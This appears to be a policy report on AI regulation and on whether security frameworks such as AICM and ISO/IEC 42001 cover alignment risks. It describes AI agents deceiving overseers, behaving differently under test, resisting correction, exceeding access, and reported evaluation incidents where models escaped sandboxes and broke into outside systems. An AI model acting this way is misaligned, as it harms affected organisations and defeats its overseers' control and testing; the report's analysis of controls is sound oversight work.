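Colorado came close to giving ISO/IEC 42001 this role. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to run a risk-management programme. A company that found and fixed its own violation would have had a defence if it otherwise complied with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI risk framework, ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent.

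That law never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which had passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to LawFuel. It does not require a risk-management programme or yearly impact assessments. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* notes that the defences have gone too, but considers this less significant than it appears. The duty to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI has also been removed, so companies have little need for defences against it.

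The new law requires companies to disclose specific facts instead. It covers technology that materially influences decisions about loans, jobs, housing, insurance, health care, education and essential public services. The developer must tell its business customers what the system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it is known to fail. A certificate does not replace these disclosures, although a company that has prepared for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit will probably have much of the material on file.

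*Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, predicts that businesses will still use the frameworks to demonstrate reasonable care. That is plausible, because a company accused of discrimination under older laws will want to show a court that it was careful. But it would depend on the court's opinion of the framework, whereas the 2024 act would have given it a statutory defence.

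Colorado's narrower AI statute is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), that a lawsuit by x.AI could delay it, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still treated that date as the deadline. The attorney general has to adopt detailed rules by the same day. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, a promise that, as the Chamber objected, doesn't bind anyone later.

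The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a safe harbour. The act bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves.

Under the act, a company can escape liability for a violation if it discovers the violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. ISO/IEC 42001 probably qualifies as such a framework, though the act does not name it.

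The framework is only one way to qualify for this protection. A company can also use the defence if it discovers the violation through its own adversarial testing or a customer complaint. Most of the bans depend on intent, so an honest company has little to fear from them. The Texas law therefore gives most firms only a modest reason to adopt a framework, even though penalties can reach $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

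### California and Illinois: published promises and outside audits

California's SB 53 applies to AI developers that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models with very large amounts of computing power. Since January 2026, each has had to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

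SB 53's wording leaves developers a lot of discretion. It does not define "industry-consensus best practices" or name a body that decides when a consensus exists. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include several of the companies covered, is an obvious place to look for a consensus. A developer could also explain that it has considered a standard and adopted only part of it.

But a developer must also comply with the framework it publishes, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to a voluntary Forum practice of testing every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. If the developer later releases a model without the test, it has broken California law, while a competitor that never made the promise has not. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them.

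California has since begun to regulate the auditors. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) summarises. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. AB 1405 requires the state to set up a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law.

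OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because California would be adding its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. That is a fair concern for a firm that already has an accredited ISO certificate and may later need a registered auditor as well. But a public register lets the state exclude bad auditors from the whole market, which a private certifier cannot do.

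AB 1405 controls who may perform these audits but does not require them. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act requires an independent outside audit every year, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*, a Taiwanese news article. Auditors need criteria for these yearly audits, and those with little time will look first at existing catalogues.

### The European Union's harmonised standards

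The EU AI Act gives private standards a more formal role. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write standards that match the act's requirements. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a finished standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a company that follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. Under this "presumption of conformity," anyone who disagrees has to show why.

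A company may ignore the standard and prove its compliance in another way, but that could be expensive. For example, the act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy but does not give a figure for each kind of product. A company that follows a recognised standard on accuracy can cite it, while one that doesn't has to persuade a regulator that its own method is just as good. Many companies will pay for the standard to avoid having to do that.

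The rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring and recruitment were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but have been delayed to 2 December 2027. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, says the delay gives insurers 16 more months to prepare. The rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from August 2028. The Commission has not yet recognised the European standard published in July 2026.

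Even then, most companies will not need an outside auditor. For credit scoring, the act lets the supplier assess its own system against the requirements and sign a declaration. So a lender's supplier could follow a harmonised standard without outside certification, unless the lender asks for it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control over the most capable models but creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord morally binding.

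The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published some after meeting with the companies. The table combines Mascellino's account of the four layers with the deadlines from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer in the September accord | What the companies agreed to in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and stop them getting into computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
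| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

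The companies will apparently write the standards themselves. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's phrase "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which suggests that each company will have its own. The companies agreed in September to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so a shared set may come later. It is not yet known whether the six sets of standards will be similar or made public.

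Each company has to hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, so an auditor may take the job without knowing what it will audit against. A company in a hurry could adopt its existing controls as its minimum standards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could easily reuse much of the paperwork behind their ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, but that paperwork would be a poor substitute for evidence that their controls can stop a model from breaking into another company's servers.

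The auditor's task is also unclear. Under the September accord, the auditor assesses whether the controls are working. Under the December statement, the companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which could mean examining the models themselves. An accounting firm might be well suited to assessing controls but badly suited to examining models, and people already disagree about who should be allowed to do either.

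Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Beyond the accord's general promise to fix problems, the companies have not said what happens if an auditor finds that a control doesn't work, and a voluntary agreement has no fine for missing a deadline. The accord's signatories did accept, though, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress did so, the standards that companies write this winter would be the natural starting point.

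### One supplier and one bank

Suppose a 40-person company called Millrace sells a bank in Denver an AI agent that reads loan applications and recommends whether to approve them. The agent runs on a language model from one of the companies that signed the White House accord.

Millrace's legal duties begin with Colorado's new law, which from 1 January 2027 requires it to give the bank a description of the agent's intended uses and known harmful uses, the categories of data it learned from (as far as Millrace knows them), its known limitations, and instructions for monitoring it and for human review. Millrace must also notify the bank within a reasonable time if it makes an update likely to change the agent's recommendations. It must keep records of all this for at least three years.

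If the bank refuses someone a loan after using the agent, it must explain the decision and the agent's part in it in plain language within 30 days. The applicant can ask for the software's name, version and developer, and can have incorrect data corrected. Where commercially reasonable, the applicant can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision. That person must look at the evidence and not simply default to the agent's recommendation. A notice the bank already sends under federal credit law can serve as the explanation if it contains everything Colorado requires.

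The company that trained the language model may have no duties under the Colorado law, which counts the maker of a component as a developer if it designs or markets the component for this kind of decision. The maker of a general-purpose model sold for writing emails and code would probably not qualify, and Millrace would have to describe the limits of a model it did not build.

The bank's lawyers will want more than the law requires. Suppose their contract requires a SOC 2 Type 2 report, either an ISO/IEC 42001 or an AIUC-1 certificate within a year, 30 days' notice before Millrace changes the underlying model, and $5 million of liability insurance. Bank regulators encourage this sort of caution. American guidance from 2023 on banks' suppliers lists outside certifications among the things a bank might review, but does not require them. Monitaur reports that newer guidance, SR 26-2, excludes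 generative AI and AI agents from the rules on how banks manage the risks of their models. Without detailed rules for agents, a cautious bank has more reason to ask for an outside certificate.

The bank can't use its contract to shift all liability onto Millrace. Holland & Knight (2026) point out that Colorado voids any contract clause that would indemnify a party for its own discriminatory use of automated decisions. So if the bank sets the agent to mark down applicants from certain neighbourhoods, it can't make Millrace pay for the resulting discrimination claim.

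To get the insurance, Millrace tells the insurer that an outside firm tests the agent every three months. Neither the law nor the bank's contract requires those tests, but Millrace's insurance now depends on them, and its contract with the bank depends on the insurance.

The table labels each demand by what backs it. It assumes that the bank also lends in Texas and has an Irish subsidiary that uses the agent for consumer loans.

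| Demand on Millrace | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the agent's uses, training data and limits, and give instructions for human review | Colorado law, from January 2027 | Legally required |
| Report important updates and keep records for three years | Colorado law, from January 2027 | Legally required |
| Meet the EU's rules for high-risk AI | EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Legally required |
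| Follow a European harmonised standard | EU AI Act's presumption of conformity | Only expected |
| Provide a SOC 2 Type 2 report | The bank's contract | Contractually required |
| Hold an ISO/IEC 42001 or AIUC-1 certificate | The bank's contract | Contractually required, with a choice |
| Give 30 days' warning of a new model | The bank's contract | Contractually required |
| Carry $5 million of liability insurance | The bank's contract | Contractually required |
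| Have outsiders test the agent every three months | Millrace's answer to its insurer | Contractually required |
| Follow NIST's generative AI profile | Texas law's safe harbour | Only expected |
| Publish answers to the AI Controls Matrix questionnaire | The bank's security team, which would find them convenient | Only expected |
| Show an audit of the underlying language model | The White House accord, which binds only its signatories | Only expected |

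Most of the private standards in the table apply through the bank's contract, so the bank can enforce or waive them. If Millrace's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate lapsed, Colorado's attorney general would have no grounds to act, and the bank might give Millrace a few months to renew it. But if Millrace hid a known fault in the agent, the attorney general could act even if the bank didn't object. Until 2030, Millrace would normally have 60 days to fix the violation before the attorney general could act, unless it was deliberate or repeated.

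The last row would be the hardest for Millrace to satisfy. Its agent could start misleading loan officers because of something in the language model, and an audit of that model might be the best available warning. SB 53 and the accord apply to the model's developer, but neither gives a 40-person customer a right to the auditor's report, so a developer with thousands of such customers can refuse Millrace's request for it.

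## Do security frameworks cover alignment-relevant risks?

A bank that buys an AI agent may worry that an attacker will take it over, or that the agent will mislead the bank's loan officers with no attacker involved. Security frameworks offer plenty of protection against the first risk. Whether a certificate helps with the second depends on what its framework requires auditors to check.

"Alignment-relevant risk" is too broad to look up in a list of controls, but five kinds of behaviour are specific enough:

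- Pursuing an unintended goal: an agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list removes every patient who misses a phone call.
- Deceiving users or overseers: an agent reports that it has checked 500 invoices after checking 50.
- Behaving differently under test: a model refuses to help with fraud when a request looks like a test, and helps otherwise.
- Resisting correction: an agent carries on with a task after its operator orders it to stop.
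- Taking access beyond the task: an agent asked to update a web page finds a password and logs in to the payroll system.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), a research and advocacy group, told the US standards agency NIST that in structured evaluations, leading AI systems have already resisted shutdown, copied themselves and hidden their aims. It argued that guidance on securing AI agents has to start from this evidence.

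### Five behaviours in four frameworks

The table compares the AI Controls Matrix (AICM), ISO/IEC 42001, AIUC-1 and OWASP's list of risks for AI agents. "Tested" means the framework requires testing for the behaviour. "Named" means it mentions the behaviour without requiring a specific test. "Incidental" means a control written for another purpose could limit or reveal the behaviour, and "absent" would mean nothing in the framework could do so.

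| Behaviour | AICM | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | OWASP's agentic list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuing an unintended goal | Named: AIS-13, sandboxing (audit steps only) | Incidental: A.6.2.4, testing | Incidental: C011, outside tests for out-of-scope outputs | Named: ASI10, rogue agents |
| Deceiving users or overseers | Incidental: LOG-16, output monitoring | Incidental: A.6.2.8, event logs | Tested: C010, outside tests for harmful outputs | Named: ASI10 |
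| Behaving differently under test | Incidental: MDS-10, performance monitoring | Incidental: A.6.2.6, monitoring in use | Incidental: C007, human review of high-risk outputs | Incidental: ASI10 |
| Resisting correction | Incidental: GRC-15, human supervision | Incidental: A.6.2.6, repairs and updates | Incidental: C009, pause and stop controls | Named: ASI10 |
| Taking access beyond the task | Tested: AIS-10, output validation, and AIS-13 | Incidental: A.6.2.8, event logs | Tested: D004, outside tests of tool use | Named: ASI02, tool misuse, and ASI03, privilege abuse |

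The AIUC-1 codes come from two unofficial guides, *AIUC-1 Pre-Certification* and a page by Open Cybersecurity, so AIUC's own numbering may have changed since.

No cell says "absent", but that is faint praise. Almost any framework requires some logging or monitoring, which is enough to earn an "incidental".

The frameworks are strongest on controlling what agents can access. AICM requires a company to restrict agents to the tools they need (IAM-18). Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), auditors also confirm that testers regularly attack the application to look for "excessive agency", meaning harmful actions that the AI takes by itself. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, AIUC-1 requires safeguards against agents' unauthorised use of software tools, and outside experts must test how agents use them.

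AIUC-1 is the only one of the four frameworks that requires a test for deception. But it puts deception in the same control as angry responses and bias, which suggests that testers mostly examine what the agent tells customers. A tester posing as a customer could catch an agent lying about a refund, but would probably not discover that the agent had told its operator it checked 500 invoices when it checked 50.

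AICM comes closest to naming unintended goals in its instructions for auditing a model provider's sandbox, where the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) tells auditors to evaluate "alignment testing processes", along with content filters and safety systems. CSA does not define alignment testing, so one auditor might expect experiments on whether the model hides its aims, while another might accept evidence that it refuses offensive requests.

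ISO/IEC 42001 covers alignment-relevant risks only incidentally, because each company sets its own risk criteria. If a company lists deception by its models as a risk, the auditor will check how the company manages it. Otherwise, the audit probably won't cover deception unless the auditor challenges the risk assessment.

The frameworks are weakest on the risk that a model behaves differently in tests than in use. None of them names this risk, and the nearest controls monitor the system in use. AICM's MDS-10, for example, requires a company to watch for sudden changes in a model's performance. This could expose a model that did well in tests and badly afterward, but only if the company used the test results as its baseline. If it took the baseline from the first month of real use, the model's performance would look steady.

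### What does OWASP mean by a "rogue agent"?

OWASP, a volunteer-based nonprofit, published the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write in the document that hundreds of experts contributed to it and that national cybersecurity agencies were among its reviewers.

Most of the ten entries concern attacks on an agent. An attacker might hijack its goal with hidden instructions (ASI01), misuse its tools (ASI02), exploit its credentials (ASI03), tamper with components it loads (ASI04) or get it to run malicious code (ASI05). They might also plant false information in its memory (ASI06) or forge messages from other agents (ASI07). ASI08 covers a single fault that spreads through connected systems. ASI09 covers people who trust an agent's polished explanation and approve something harmful.

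ASI10, "Rogue Agents", is different. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that some agents have shown "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action", and cite an incident at the coding platform Replit in which an agent deleted a customer's live database after the customer had told it to change nothing.

This is a clear statement of alignment-relevant risk in a list that many security teams use. *OWASP ASI10*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, gives more detailed examples, including agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives, agents that copy themselves to survive a shutdown attempt, and agents that exploit the measure used to score them.

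OWASP's entry on rogue agents covers both misaligned agents and agents that an attacker has taken over. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* defines rogue agents as "drifting or being compromised", and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes them as "compromised or misaligned". These two problems need different fixes. A company can replace an agent that an attacker has altered with a clean copy, but if the agent learned the behaviour in training, the copy will behave the same way.

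The remedies fit the first problem better. Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications*, another vendor's guide, lists strict governance, sandboxing, behavioural monitoring and kill switches. These can limit the damage from either kind of rogue agent. Most companies can't do more than that, because they buy their models from someone else and can't retrain them. The developer could investigate how the behaviour arose, but Aikido's summary doesn't list that as a remedy.

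OWASP's list is also not a standard that a company passes or fails, but it can affect audits because other bodies borrow from it. For example, AICM auditors look for "excessive agency", which comes from OWASP's earlier list for language-model applications. CSA could add rogue agents to the risks its audits cover in the same way.

### AICM's nine threats

CSA links every control in the matrix to one or more of nine categories of threat. ReversingLabs, a software-security company, explains them as follows:

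- Model manipulation: an attacker tricks the model into producing false or misleading results.
- Data poisoning: bad data, planted or accidental, teaches the model wrong patterns.
- Sensitive data disclosure: private information leaks out.
- Model theft: someone copies the model or works out how it was built.
- Model or service failure: bugs, broken hardware or hallucinations make the output unreliable.
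- Insecure supply chain: the software, models, data or hardware that the company obtains from others have flaws.
- Insecure apps and plugins: connected software gives attackers a way in.
- Denial of service: an attacker makes the service unavailable.
- Loss of governance or compliance: the application breaks company policy or the law, and the company may face penalties.

An AI system with unintended aims doesn't fit well into any of these. "Loss of governance" concerns breaches of rules and the resulting liability, not loss of control over the AI. "Failure" is closer, since a company could reasonably say that an agent that lies to its operator has failed. But ReversingLabs' examples are accidents, and a team planning for accidents probably wouldn't plan for a system that hides its mistakes.

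CSA's instructions on risk management also omit unintended goals from their examples of risks. Auditors check whether a model provider's programme considers risks such as bias, declining accuracy, data leaks, attacks on the model and the integrity of its training data. If one of these is missing, they look for a documented reason. A company that never considered unintended goals would not have to explain why.

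### Why the mapping figures can't reveal AICM's gaps

CSA has compared AICM with five other frameworks, checking whether each one has an equivalent for each of AICM's 247 controls. Bregkou gives the results.

| Framework | AICM controls fully matched | Partly matched | Not matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| BSI AIC4 | 210 (85%) | 34 (14%) | 3 (1%) |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 (59%) | 97 (39%) | 5 (2%) |
| AIUC-1 | 70 (28%) | 73 (30%) | 104 (42%) |
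| EU AI Act | 50 (20%) | 112 (45%) | 85 (34%) |
| NIST's AI risk framework and generative AI profile | 18 (7%) | 119 (48%) | 110 (45%) |

AIC4 is a German catalogue of criteria for AI cloud services. The "BSI" in its name is Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, not the British Standards Institution.

The 7% shows that NIST's AI frameworks have many gaps that AICM fills, but only in the subjects that AICM covers. Suppose another framework had ten requirements, all on detecting deceptive models, and AICM had none of them. CSA would find no match for any of its 247 controls and give that framework 0%. A framework that copied AICM word for word would score 100%, even though it would have all the same omissions.

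A low score can be misleading. AIUC-1 lacks 104 AICM controls, but 97 of them concern general company security, which it leaves to other standards by design. Bregkou makes a similar point about NIST's AI frameworks, which leave the security of data centres and encryption keys to other NIST documents.

Finding out what AICM lacks would require the reverse comparison, checking AIUC-1's requirements against AICM's controls. AIUC-1's third-party test for deceptive outputs is a good first requirement to check. The nearest AICM control is probably TVM-07, which requires periodic tests by independent outsiders. Its instructions direct auditors to tests for stealing a model, recovering its training data or evading its defences. These are all attacks on the model, so AICM has at most a partial match for AIUC-1's test.

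Open Security Architecture compared the earlier version of AICM with SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and judged that the catalogue covers AICM's controls by 74.4% on average. This estimate is rough because some of the explanations don't match their controls. For example, the one for agents' security boundaries discusses the systems used to train models. Still, the estimate suggests that most of AICM is conventional security applied to AI.

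For *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), five researchers read NIST's AI risk framework and two European ones line by line for security gaps, and four industry experts checked the findings. They identified 136 concerns and calculated that NIST's framework left 69% of its identified risks unaddressed. But they counted a passage as a concern only if following it could weaken security, for example by exposing sensitive data. They would not have counted a passage that let an agent lie to its operator without opening forbidden files. A similar study of alignment-relevant risks would be more useful for judging AICM.

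### Controls that work whatever the motive

Security specialists reasonably reply that a company can stop an agent's misbehavior without knowing its cause. Suppose an agent that manages cloud-computing costs tries to delete a company's backups. It might have misunderstood its instructions, an attacker might have hijacked it, or it might have learned in training that lower bills earn higher scores. If its account has no permission to delete backups, the attempt will fail in all three cases.

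AICM also requires companies to log a model's inputs and outputs and to protect the logs from alteration. This protection is as useful against an agent that misreports its own work as it is against an intruder covering their tracks. CSA's instructions mention using input logs to investigate "AI model misbehavior incidents", and give agent misbehaviour as an example of what an incident plan might cover.

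These controls are also easier to check than a model's aims. An auditor can look up an agent's permissions in a few minutes and get a definite answer. Nobody has an equally reliable way to establish that a model has no hidden goals, so it would be unwise to delay permission controls while researchers look for one.

Diana Kelley, chief information security officer at Noma Security, said "Don't rely on intent, rely on controls" in SecureWorld's *Second Lab, Same Failure* (2026). She argued that an agent should never have more access than its task requires, whether it is solving a test problem or doing real work.

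### Where access controls run out

An agent can do a lot of harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a drug company has an agent summarise 300 reports of side effects for a safety committee, and the agent leaves out the 12 most serious ones. It had permission to read every report and to write the summary. The log accurately records the misleading summary, but someone has to read the original reports to notice the omission, and the company may be using the agent because it doesn't have the staff to do that.

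Tighter permissions would not help here, because the agent has to read the reports to summarise them. Owners have to trust an agent with more access to get more use from it.

Security controls also don't examine how training produced the behaviour. AICM's controls on training are mostly about protecting it. For MDS-01, on the security of the training systems, auditors examine the code, data handling and infrastructure. For DSP-21, on data poisoning, they check whether the company would notice corrupted data. Even with genuine data and no attacker, a developer could pass both and still train a model with a scoring system that rewards it for appearing to finish a task.

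Tests might catch the resulting behaviour, but only if the model behaves normally during them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real tasks. In 200 realistic tests, the tester should see about ten failures. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well in those, it might misbehave only in the other 20. The tester should then see about one failure and will think the model is ten times safer than it is. If the model recognises every test, running more won't reveal the misbehaviour.

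A framework could require testers to look for signs that a model recognised the test, or to compare test results with logs of real work. The controls in the table require neither. This gap also weakens AIUC-1's quarterly tests, though they are still much better than no tests, especially for models that don't try to hide anything.

### The 2026 evaluation incidents

In the incidents that AI companies disclosed in summer 2026, the tests themselves caused the harm. Cloud Security Alliance's *Four AI Escapes* (2026) counts four incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed between 21 and 30 July. In each, a model being tested for its hacking skills reached another organisation's real systems. *Downwind of the Labs* (Mogull, 2026) reports that Meta later disclosed a similar incident, in which a model escaped through a setup mistake at an outside testing firm.

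When OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, they were looking for the answers to the test.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs and three models. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a computer and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but they had it because an outside partner had set up the environment incorrectly.

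The models treated the real systems they found as part of the exercise and got into them through basic weaknesses such as poor passwords. Anthropic reported no evidence that any of the models had tried to escape.

### Would the controls have prevented these incidents?

Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, whatever the models believed. AICM's sandboxing control covers this. Auditors are supposed to get an inventory of the company's systems, including "model evaluation environments", and inspect a sample chosen by risk. If the sample had included the partner's environment, an auditor who tested the connection could have found the mistake. OpenAI's case is harder because its models broke out of the sandbox through a flaw that nobody knew about. An auditor could have confirmed that the sandbox was set up correctly without finding that flaw.

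Anthropic must have kept detailed logs to review so many runs, but the earliest incident, from April, came to light only in July. An audit would have been unlikely to find it sooner. Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so an auditor who picked 25 runs at random would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of seeing any of the six, and one who picked 1,000 would have had only about a 4% chance. Anthropic has since said it is expanding its continuous monitoring of test records, which is a much better way to find rare events.

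Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models reached did not notice until Anthropic told them. Stronger passwords and better monitoring at the organisations would also have helped.

So far this supports the security specialists, but security controls can't explain why the three models behaved differently. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that the systems were real and carried on each time. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. The third model, a research prototype, stopped after working out that its target was real and had nothing to do with the exercise.

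Collin Hogue-Spears of the software-security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that "a model's own judgment is not a containment control". That is right for a test environment, which a laboratory can and should seal. It is less helpful to a company that wants an agent to maintain its live servers, because the agent can't do that job in a sealed environment. That company would want to know which of the three models it is buying, and it can't learn that from an audit of the laboratory's sandbox.

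The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is inconsistent on this point. Mogull, its chief analyst, advises companies to isolate agents on the assumption that they are adversarial, and to monitor them without relying on the agents' own logs. But the text of AICM's control on agent boundaries only tells companies, in one sentence, to establish them. CSA tells auditors of model providers to evaluate safety mechanisms inside the model, such as its refusals, as "the first line of security boundary enforcement". The audit steps under IAM-18, which is supposed to limit agents' access, concern the use of people's data in training and don't mention agents. An auditor who followed these instructions closely might never check for the measures Mogull recommends.

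It is also debatable whether these were failures of alignment. Anthropic's models were doing the task they had been given, on the basis of false information, and Anthropic wrote that Claude "did what capture-the-flag exercises train cyber experts to do". Anthropic has an obvious interest in that interpretation, though it has agreed to a review by METR, which evaluates AI models. The runs in which Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and continued are harder to excuse as a misunderstanding. OpenAI's models seem more likely to have been pursuing an unintended goal, since they went after the answers instead of solving the problems.

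In Anthropic's incidents, models also did harm at least partly because they classified their situation as a test. The usual worry is instead that a model will behave well for that reason. In both cases, the behaviour depends on how the model classifies its situation, and AICM's monitoring controls don't include a requirement for companies to record this.

### Did the laboratories' certificates cover their tests?

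Both laboratories hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic had one by October 2025, about six months before the first of its incidents, so an outside auditor had already approved how it managed AI within the certificate's scope.

It is not clear whether that scope, or OpenAI's, included the environments where the companies tested their models. Neither SecureWorld nor Mogull mentions the certificates. A customer who wanted to know could ask the certifier.

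Whether the test environments were within the certificate's scope affects what can be concluded about certification from the incidents. If they were outside it, the auditors had no reason to look at them, and a customer reassured by the certificate was relying on it for something it didn't cover. If they were inside it, the auditors should have asked how the company assessed the risk of a model escaping and how it supervised its testing partner. The company could have had good answers to both questions and still suffered the incident, because ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't require anyone to try to break out of the sandbox.

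Even a certificate with the right scope would have done little to help Hugging Face. Mogull compares the incidents to a chemical leak that drifts over a nearby town, because the affected organisations had not chosen to take part in the tests and had no contract with the laboratory about them. AICM defines five roles, and an organisation has none of them just because a stray model enters its servers. The matrix's control on incident response, SEF-03, requires a plan for notifying affected customers and other critical business partners. It doesn't mention organisations that have no relationship with the company, so whether anyone tells them depends on the law and the company's sense of responsibility.

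## Can loss of control be written as an auditable requirement?

The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) is trying to fill some of the gaps in its AI Controls Matrix (AICM) with an extension called the Catastrophic Risk Annex. The Annex covers loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, and other disasters on a similar scale. CSA wants to write controls for these risks that an auditor can check, as auditors already check whether a company encrypts its backups.

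CSA's charity, the CSAI Foundation, launched the project in April 2026 with money from Coefficient Giving, which Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* describes as a philanthropic organisation "backing long-horizon AI safety work". In this case, at least, a security body has taken up alignment-relevant risk. CSA has not stated the size of the grant on its project page.

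### What has CSA promised, and what has it published?

A group of experts in AI safety, cybersecurity and national security is supposed to write the controls. CSA's chief technology officer, Daniele Catteddu, and its chief scientific officer, John Yeoh, lead the project, according to CSAI Foundation's *Catastrophic Risk Annex*. Qualified experts and members of the foundation's advisory committee can join the group. The committee includes people from leading AI laboratories, so companies that face the audits may again help to write the controls. CSA does not name the group's members on the project page, so outsiders can't tell how many of them study AI safety.

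Reavis (2026), chief executive of the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), writes in *Securing the Agentic Control Plane* that the experts will use the Delphi method, in which participants usually score each item separately, see a summary of everyone's scores and then score again. The table gives the timetable from CSA's *The Catastrophic Risk Annex* (2026).

| Phase | Planned dates | What CSA promised |
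|---|---|---|
| 1 | June to September 2026 | Auditable controls, a catalogue of high-risk scenarios and a list of the evidence required |
| 2 | October to December 2026 | Methods for testing the controls consistently |
| 3 | January to June 2027 | Pilot assessments with AI laboratories, other companies and cloud providers, and training for assessors |
| 4 | July to December 2027 | Entries on the public STAR registry and a report on the state of catastrophic-risk controls |

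The project may be running late. In August 2026, Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced it again, this time with three phases, and wrote that the expert group "will convene", although the group was already at work, according to the project page. The first phase was due to end in September, but the 20 latest items in Cloud Security Alliance's *CSA Research Publications*, the newest dated 4 November, include no Annex controls. The CSAI Foundation was still describing the work as "defining" the controls in November. The group may have unreleased drafts.

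### Four requirements from an early draft

A draft that appeared on CSA's research site in March 2026 would require such controls, including a written limit on what an AI system may do by itself, a full stop within sixty seconds, human approval that nobody can skip, and automatic suspension if the system shows "goal drift".

The draft is older than the project, and CSA does not mention it in the launch announcements or on the project page. There is no sign that the expert group has adopted it. The draft is still a fair illustration, because CSA's examples of what the Annex will test include approval steps and kill switches, and its planned groups of controls include limits on autonomy.

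To judge whether a requirement is auditable, it helps to ask what evidence an auditor would see, whether two competent auditors could disagree about it, and whether a system could pass while the danger remains.

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to run the pumps and set the chlorine dose at a treatment works. The managers have told it to keep the water safe at the lowest possible cost.

### A written limit on autonomous action

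The company might write that the agent can change the chlorine dose by up to 5% without human approval. An auditor would check the written limit, the settings in the dosing software that enforce it, and a log of the agent's changes. If the log contains an unapproved change of 9%, the company fails the audit.

Two auditors could disagree if the company words the limit loosely. One might apply the 5% to each change and pass an agent that raised the dose by 5% a day for a week, a total increase of about 41% (1.05⁷ − 1). Another might read 5% as the limit for the whole week and fail the company on the same log. The company can fix this with clearer wording, for example by adding a maximum dose.

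An auditor can confirm that the software enforces the 5% limit, but it takes a water engineer to say whether 5% is safe. A company that chooses its own limit also has a reason to choose a high one, and ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. CSA's catalogue of high-risk scenarios could help if the expert group used it to set maximum limits for particular uses.

### A full stop within sixty seconds

This is the easiest of the four to audit because the auditor can ask for a drill and time it. Sixty seconds is realistic for a well-equipped developer. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the models running on the company's research computers and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it.

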